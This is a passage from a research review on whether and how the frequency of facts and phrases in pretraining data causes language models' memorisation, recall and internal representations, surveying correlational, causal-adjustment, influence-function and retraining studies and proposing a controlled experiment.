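Exact matches are of little use for studying tasks such as translation, where a model can rely on its training data without repeating a long passage. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) instead count pairs of phrases, one from the question and one from the correct answer. An embedding model selects pairs with similar meanings, such as an English phrase and its French translation. Wang and colleagues divide the number of documents in the Pile that contain both phrases by how often the question's phrase occurs, much as Jia and colleagues did with symptoms and diagnoses. They then calculate the rank correlation between this rate and the probability that a Pythia model gives to the answer's phrase. They treat a high correlation as a sign of memorisation and a low one as a sign of generalisation.

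| Task | Correlation, phrases of three tokens | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | above 0.35 | rises |
| Exam questions that need knowledge | above 0.25 | falls |
| Translation | not significant | more unseen phrase pairs |
| School mathematics | not significant | further from the corpus statistics |

The result for trivia fits the evidence that models recall frequent facts better. For translation, the models did better in languages with more matching phrase pairs in the Pile, but how often a pair appeared didn't predict the probability of the translated phrase. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learn a general skill from the text and transfer it between languages.

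The claim that mathematics relies on generalisation is less convincing. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, and a model that gets nearly everything wrong can depart from the statistics of its training data without generalising. More generally, a missing correlation may only mean that the counts are a poor measure of what matters for the task.

Wang and colleagues also tried to encourage memorisation or generalisation by having GPT-4o rewrite the instructions for trivia and mathematics with phrases that were either common or rare in the training data. All five models did better on trivia with common phrases and better on mathematics with rare ones. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, accuracy on trivia was 28.7% with common phrases and 23.2% with rare ones. The differences in mathematics were at most 1.6 percentage points. They tested only one instruction of each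 kind per task, so other differences in wording could explain the results.

### Does a larger model copy more?

Larger models produce more new phrase pairs in translation, which seems to contradict the finding that larger Pythia models repeat more text. Wang and colleagues suggest that the earlier study encouraged memorisation by using prompts from the same kind of text as the Pile. But Merrill and colleagues compared model sizes without any prompt, so this can't be the whole explanation.

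The two studies also differ in that one measured the share of sequences that were new, while the other counted new phrase pairs. A small model that can barely translate produces few correct phrase pairs, so it may also produce fewer new ones.

*Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent effect of model size on how much models repeat from their training data. Models finished short stories, wrote lines of poetry and suggested unusual uses for tools. Between OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, the share of n-grams not found in the training data barely changed for stories and tools, but rose by about 20% for poetry. The effect of model size probably depends on the writing task.

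### New text and good text

A model can avoid repeating its training data by writing nonsense. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore combine the share of unseen n-grams, $o$, with a quality score from GPT-4o, $q$, also between 0 and 1:

$$\text{novelty} = \frac{2oq}{o+q}$$

A line of poetry with originality $o = 0.9$ and quality $q = 0.1$ has a novelty score of only 0.18. Raising the temperature made OLMo's text more original but eventually lowered its quality, so its novelty rose and then fell.

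Instruction tuning improved both parts of the score. In poetry, the share of unseen 5-grams rose from 41% for OLMo-7B to 71% for its instruction-tuned version, and the quality score rose from 0.39 to 0.62. An earlier study found that instruction tuning makes text less original. Padmakumar and colleagues think that study may have reached the opposite result because it searched a large collection of web text instead of the models' own training data.

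In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in fiction from the *New Yorker* and in passages by two OLMo models. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense and fitted its context. The researchers measured each expression's novelty by how improbable it was under an ∞-gram model of the OLMo training data.

The writers were more likely to judge an expression creative if it was more novel. They found only about 7% of all expressions original, so most judgments would be expected to be negative even in the most novel quarter, where about 91% were. The measure also misses some good writing. One writer praised the line "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" for its effect in the story, although its words are quite predictable from the corpus.

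In the OLMo models' passages, more novel expressions were less likely to fit their context, while in the human stories novelty made no difference. A low match rate can therefore reflect a model's mistakes as well as its originality.

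## When does a link between frequency and a model amount to a cause?

Frequency is a cause if changing only how often something appears in the training text would change the model. It doesn't have to be the only cause. Several teams have changed the training text and found that facts became easier or harder for a model to recall. Nobody appears to have tested linear maps or SAE features this way, so the evidence that pretraining frequency shapes them is still correlational.

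### What else differs between common and rare facts

Frequent facts have advantages besides frequency. The capital of France is more famous than the capital of a small island state, so it appears more in quizzes and school exercises, which resemble the questions researchers ask models. Writers have also phrased it in many more ways. It is more likely to appear in encyclopedias and newspapers, and developers often repeat such sources in training data and filter out worse ones. Tokenizers usually keep the short names "France" and "Paris" whole but tend to split rarer names into several pieces. A model has probably also learned related facts, such as where the French president lives, which give it more than one way to reach the answer.

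A confounder is a factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Fame is a clear example. Varied wording is harder to classify, because more documents usually bring more wordings, and the variety may be part of how frequency affects the model. Repeating one sentence a thousand times therefore tests a different effect from adding a thousand different sentences.

A confounder can produce a large correlation by itself. Suppose a researcher tests a model on 100 famous facts and 100 obscure ones. The subject and object co-occur often for 90 of the famous facts and for 10 of the obscure ones. The model recalls 80% of the famous facts and 20% of the obscure ones, and co-occurrence makes no difference within either group:

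| | Famous facts recalled | Obscure facts recalled | All facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that co-occur often | 72 of 90 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |
| Pairs that rarely co-occur | 8 of 10 (80%) | 18 of 90 (20%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

The last column shows a gap of 48 percentage points, yet adding more co-occurrences to an obscure fact wouldn't help the model at all.

If the researcher knows which facts are famous, the remedy is to compare facts within each group and then average over the groups:

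$$P(\text{recall}\mid do(\text{often})) = \sum_z P(\text{recall}\mid \text{often}, z)\,P(z) = 0.8\times 0.5 + 0.2\times 0.5 = 0.5$$

Here $z$ is the group, and "do" means setting the co-occurrence to a value instead of observing it. The calculation for rare pairs also gives 0.5, so the estimated effect is correctly zero.

But adjusting for a rough measure of fame isn't enough. Suppose the researcher judges fame by page views and mislabels a random fifth of the famous facts and a random fifth of the obscure ones. The model recalls 78% of the frequent pairs and 38% of the rare ones among the facts labelled famous, and 62% and 22% among those labelled obscure. The adjusted effect is 40 points, so the adjustment has removed only a sixth of the false effect.

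### Adjusting with a causal graph

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) applied this kind of adjustment to 32 BERT-type models, which fill in a missing word in a sentence. They first drew a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The graph determines which variables they have to adjust for. It also shows their assumptions, because leaving out an arrow means assuming there is no direct effect.

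Elazar and colleagues wanted to know whether a model fills in the object that most often appears with the subject, regardless of the sentence's meaning. For each subject, they compared how often a model predicted the most frequent object with how often it predicted the second most frequent. For example, "Safari" shares a sentence with "Apple" 269 times in the training text and with "Google" 256 times. They adjusted for the co-occurrence count, grouped into five ranges.

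The word that appears most often with a subject is often also the true answer, so a model could favour it because it has learned the fact. The researchers therefore added sentences with a different meaning that call for the same type of answer, such as "Paris is not the capital of" followed by a blank. A model that relies on co-occurrence would still fill in "France". They calculated that a model that always answers correctly would show an effect of only 0.23 points.

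The effect was 18.5 points for the standard BERT model. It averaged 17.8 points over 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting points, and was close to zero for models with random weights. The effect also depended on the relation, ranging from 0.01 points for people's occupations to 57.6 for capitals. The overall effect was only 5.8 points for a version of RoBERTa that the team trained itself.

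Both objects in the comparison belong to the same subject and the same sentence, so the subject's fame can't explain the difference, but the object's fame might, because the graph has no variable for how common an object is in general. The ranges are also wide. The top one includes both "Paris" and "France", which share a sentence 31,535 times, and "Paris" and "Germany", which share one 3,042 times.

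A model that overlooks the word "not" would also put "France" in the blank, even if it had learned the capital from a few clear statements. The effect shows that the subject makes the model output the object regardless of the rest of the sentence, but it is weaker evidence that the number of co-occurrences is responsible. More generally, Elazar and colleagues have to assume that they have observed every variable that affects both the co-occurrence and the prediction, which they acknowledge nobody can test. They examined only the models' predictions, not their hidden states.

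### Estimating the influence of documents

Influence functions start from individual documents instead of counts. During training, each document changes the weights a little, in the direction given by its gradient. If that change also makes the model better at completing "The capital of France is", the document supports the answer. The standard estimate is

$$\text{change in } L(q) \approx -\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(d)$$

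where $L(q)$ is the model's loss on the question and its answer, $\nabla L(q)$ and $\nabla L(d)$ are the gradients for the question and the document, and the matrix $H$ corrects for the shape of the loss. A negative result means that adding the document lowers the loss. With two weights and no correction, a question with gradient (2, 1) and a document with gradient (3, −1) give −(6 − 1) = −5, so the document helps. A document with gradient (−1, 2) gives 0 and should make no difference.

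A real gradient has one number for each weight. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues compressed each gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model to 65,536 numbers. They also scaled all gradients to the same length, because otherwise long, irrelevant documents ranked highest. The model's training corpus, C4, has 365 million passages, and the stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

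The researchers used TrackStar to find the most influential passages for 5,415 facts, and compared them with the passages found by BM25, the standard search formula. To check a passage's influence, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They averaged this increase over the top ten passages for each fact.

| Method | How high the first passage stating the fact ranks (1 = always first) | Average rise in the answer's probability |
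|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11 points |

So the passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most increase the probability of the answer. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90.

Some of the influential passages help the model guess. Given the prompt "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of", the model correctly answered "Addis Ababa". The most influential passage was about a different man, a professor in California called Alemayehu Mariam, and may have strengthened a link between the first name and Ethiopia. Other results look like noise, such as a podcast about the film *Happy Gilmore* that ranked as influential for the fact that Cadillac comes from Detroit.

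If this is right, co-occurrence counts include many documents with little effect and leave out others that matter. But the test favours TrackStar, which chooses passages by their gradients in the finished model. The test then trains the model for one more step, along almost the same gradient. A passage from which the model learned a fact early in training may have little effect when the model is trained on it again at the end. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues suspect that this is one reason fewer of the top passages state the fact when its subject and object co-occur more than 10,000 times. They also found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact when the model was larger or had been trained for longer.

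Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, used TrackStar on Olmo 3 7B to find out which kinds of text support social reasoning. They sorted Dolma 3 into 576 categories by topic and format, sampled 5.68 million documents, and averaged the influence of each category on four benchmarks. Estimates for single documents were too noisy to interpret. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) points out that such estimates are meaningful only if the model trained on the documents, which outsiders can confirm only for a fully open model.

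Influence scores for SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, correlated only weakly (0.06 to 0.22) with those for the other three benchmarks, which cover science and exam knowledge. The scores for those three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. Customer-support text about literature was the most helpful category for SocialIQA but had a negative influence on the other three.

Matlin and colleagues then checked the estimates by making the model unlearn documents. For each topic, they compared the damage from unlearning influential documents with the damage from unlearning random documents on the same topic, in 72 pairs of runs:

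| Benchmark | Extra damage from unlearning influential documents | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 points | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 points | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 points | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 points | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The random controls matter because unlearning almost anything can damage a model. The estimates passed this check for SocialIQA but failed it for ARC-Challenge, where unlearning random documents had a slightly larger effect. Each benchmark's influence map therefore needs its own check before anyone relies on it.

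The maps also don't measure the effect of frequency. Each score is an average per document, and the largest category has more than 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest, so a small category can have a high score and still contribute little to the model. Influence functions use the model's weights, but both studies measured answers and their probabilities, and the gradients don't show how the model represents a fact.

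### Removing text and training again

The most direct way to test a cause is to change it. In their study of trivia questions, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4 and another on C4 with some documents removed. They counted the documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, took 100 questions from each range of counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), and deleted all the documents counted for those questions. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many such documents. There was little difference on questions with few, because the first model rarely answered those correctly either.

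The drop in accuracy after the documents were deleted is good evidence that the model needed them, but weaker evidence about co-occurrence, because deleting a document about Dante and Florence also deletes its other information about Dante. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Comparing the two models on questions of similar frequency whose documents were not deleted would show how much of the drop came from the shorter training.

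Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made much smaller changes. They found facts that OLMo 2 first got right at a particular early checkpoint and kept getting right later. They went back to the checkpoint just before that one, replaced documents in the next stretch of training data, and retrained the model on it, for 500 steps with the 1-billion-parameter model and 150 with the 7-billion-parameter model. They kept everything else the same, including the order of the other documents.

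In one version, they replaced the documents that contained both the subject and the object of a chosen fact, 0.5% to 4.7% of the total. Accuracy on these facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation. In a broader version, they replaced every document that mentioned the subject or the object, 17% to 44% of the total, and the model learned none of the chosen facts. In both versions, accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

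They also moved documents with both names into an earlier stretch, and the model learned more of those facts early, so co-occurrence has an effect in both directions. But most of what the model learned in that stretch didn't depend on the co-occurrences in it. Earlier co-occurrences may have brought the model close to the right answer, or documents that mention only one of the names may have helped. The harsher version can't distinguish between these explanations because it removes both kinds of document at once.

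Nadkarni and colleagues got different results from repeated runs on identical data, which they attributed to the way training is split across processors. They therefore ran each condition five times. Kandpal and colleagues compared two single training runs, which makes any small difference between them harder to interpret.

For questions without an obvious subject and object, Nadkarni and colleagues used search methods to choose which documents to replace. When they replaced the documents that BM25 ranked highly for a set of science questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 90% to 48%. Documents that share words with a question evidently matter a lot for learning the answer, even if TrackStar can find others with more influence on a finished model.

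In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed a whole topic from the pretraining data to prevent models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their stricter filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of the documents. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with and without the filter. Unlike Kandpal and colleagues, they kept the amount of training the same by repeating some documents for the filtered models.

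The filtered models did no better than chance when questions on the topic came without a list of possible answers. Their general abilities didn't measurably suffer. Their knowledge of the topic also stayed low after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, whereas other researchers had undone most earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. This suggests that the filtered models never stored most of the knowledge, rather than storing it and failing to produce it. The experiment doesn't show how many documents a model needs, because it compares training on nearly all of a topic's documents with training on nearly none. O'Brien and colleagues tested only what the models could answer, but released the models so that others can study the effect on internal mechanisms.

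### Adding facts that nobody has written about

Invented facts avoid most confounders because they appear in the training data only where researchers put them. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) added passages about invented people and events, such as the fortieth government of Mars, while continuing to train OLMo checkpoints on Dolma. Each passage appeared once, ten times in the same words, or ten times in different words, with 100 steps between appearances.

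Each appearance immediately raised the probability of the right answer, but the gain then faded. The model lost about as much of the gain between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Exact copies raised the probability more than paraphrases did, but that gain faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two had reached a similar level. Ten appearances can therefore have different effects depending on their wording and when the effect is measured.

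An appearance late in training raised the probability by no more than an early one. A larger model gained more from each appearance.

If the gain from one appearance disappears completely before the next, a fact can never build up enough probability for the model to produce it. Chang, Park and colleagues propose that a model can only learn a fact if the interval between appearances is below some limit, and that very rare facts exceed it. This would make the rate of appearances decisive, whereas the threshold for linear maps seemed to depend on the total. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since one concerns the probability of an answer and the other the form of a representation. The team extrapolated the limit from the fading curve and didn't test it with facts that appear that rarely. The limit also depends on the training set-up. With batches a sixteenth of the size, the estimated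 number of tokens until a gain disappears was dozens of times smaller.

Running several experiments in one training run reduces the cost of training, which is the usual objection to experiments that change the training data. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments this way, including tests of memorisation, mathematical reasoning and invented facts. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens, 1.8% of which they had changed. The run took 15 days on eight H100 processors. The comparison model started from the same weights and trained on the same batches, apart from the changes.

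In the experiment on invented facts, a program adjusted how often the facts appeared as training went on. Every 1,000 steps, it measured the probability the model assigned to the facts and used the result to set their frequency for the next steps. At the end, this probability was 0.05, close to the target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly. Text about the facts made up 26 million tokens, roughly one in every 8,000 training tokens.

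Frequency clearly affects recall here, since the program could change the probability by changing the frequency. But when the program adjusts frequency in response to the model, a correlation between frequency and recall can be misleading. If the program adjusted each fact separately, the facts that were hardest for the model to learn would appear most often, and frequent facts might look harder to learn. Experiments that measure how much each appearance contributes to recall need to set the frequencies beforehand, preferably at random.

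Several experiments can share one training run only if they don't affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked this by training a checkpoint briefly on the data for one experiment at a time and measuring the outcomes of the others. They found no significant effects. The same check did detect links between benchmarks. Training on the answers to one set of school science questions raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 points. Facts about the same person or country could be linked in a similar way, so they may not be suitable for separate conditions in one run.

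### The missing experiment on internal structure

All five teams that changed the training text measured what the model produces:

| Experiment | Change to the training text | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | Removed about 30% of C4 | Accuracy on trivia questions |
| Nadkarni and colleagues | Replaced documents in a short stretch of training | Accuracy in choosing the right answer |
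| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtered out a whole topic | Accuracy, also after further training |
| Chang, Park and colleagues | Added invented facts, once or ten times | Probability of the right answer |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk | Added invented facts at an adjustable frequency | Probability and accuracy |

Someone could fit LREs to Nadkarni and colleagues' retrained checkpoints now, but would probably learn little. Their smaller model had trained on only about 6 billion tokens by the end of the later stretch, while Merullo and colleagues fitted their first maps after 41 billion. A few hundred steps may also be too few for a linear map to form or disappear.

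A better test would add invented relations to a complete training run, such as one linking made-up clubs to the animals on their badges. The relations must be new as well as the subjects, because the model could otherwise learn the mapping from text about real things. Suppose there are 60 such relations with 50 subjects each, and every subject appears in 10,000 short passages. A random draw decides for each relation whether the answer appears in 100, 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 of each subject's passages. These counts fall on both sides of OLMo-1B's threshold of about 4,400. At 50 tokens per passage, the added text would total 1.5 billion tokens, or 0.7% of a run like Bordt and Pawelczyk's.

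The researchers would then measure accuracy, faithfulness and the causality score at several checkpoints. Assigning frequencies at random would spread relations with simpler names or fewer possible answers about evenly across the levels. With 15 relations per level and scores that typically vary by 0.25 within a level, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.26 between two levels. OLMo-7B's score for star constellations differs from 0.9, which counts as nearly perfect, by more than that.

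The most informative frequency levels would be those at which the model already recalls almost all the facts. If the causality score is higher at 10,000 co-occurrences than at 3,000 while accuracy is the same, frequency increases linearity in some way other than by teaching the model the facts. If the score rises only where accuracy does, the linear map probably forms as the model learns the facts, and frequency matters because it helps the model learn them.

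This design can't separate the number of co-occurrences from the share of the subject's appearances that include the answer, because every subject appears equally often. Under the salience account, the share may matter more. The researchers could test this by adding relations in which the answer always appears with the subject 1,000 times, while the subject appears 1,000 times in half of the relations and 10,000 times in the other half. If only the count matters, both halves should have equally good maps.

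The same run could include made-up names at different frequencies to test SAE features. All the names would be equally common in the text used to train the SAEs.

Invented facts lack the connections that real facts have, such as those between Paris and the other facts a model has learned about France, so a real relation might need fewer co-occurrences than an invented one. The experiment would therefore show whether co-occurrence has an effect more reliably than it would show where the threshold lies for countries and capitals.

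Starting with O'Brien and colleagues' models would take less compute, because they already exist. Researchers could train SAEs on the filtered and unfiltered models with the same text, then compare the features for ordinary biological terms that the filter removed along with the dangerous material. They could also fit LREs to harmless relations from the topic, such as microbes and the families they belong to. The two models have the same architecture and trained on the same amount of text, so a consistent difference would be the first experimental evidence that removing text from pretraining changes these structures. However, it would show the effect of filtering a whole topic, not of changing co-occurrence alone.
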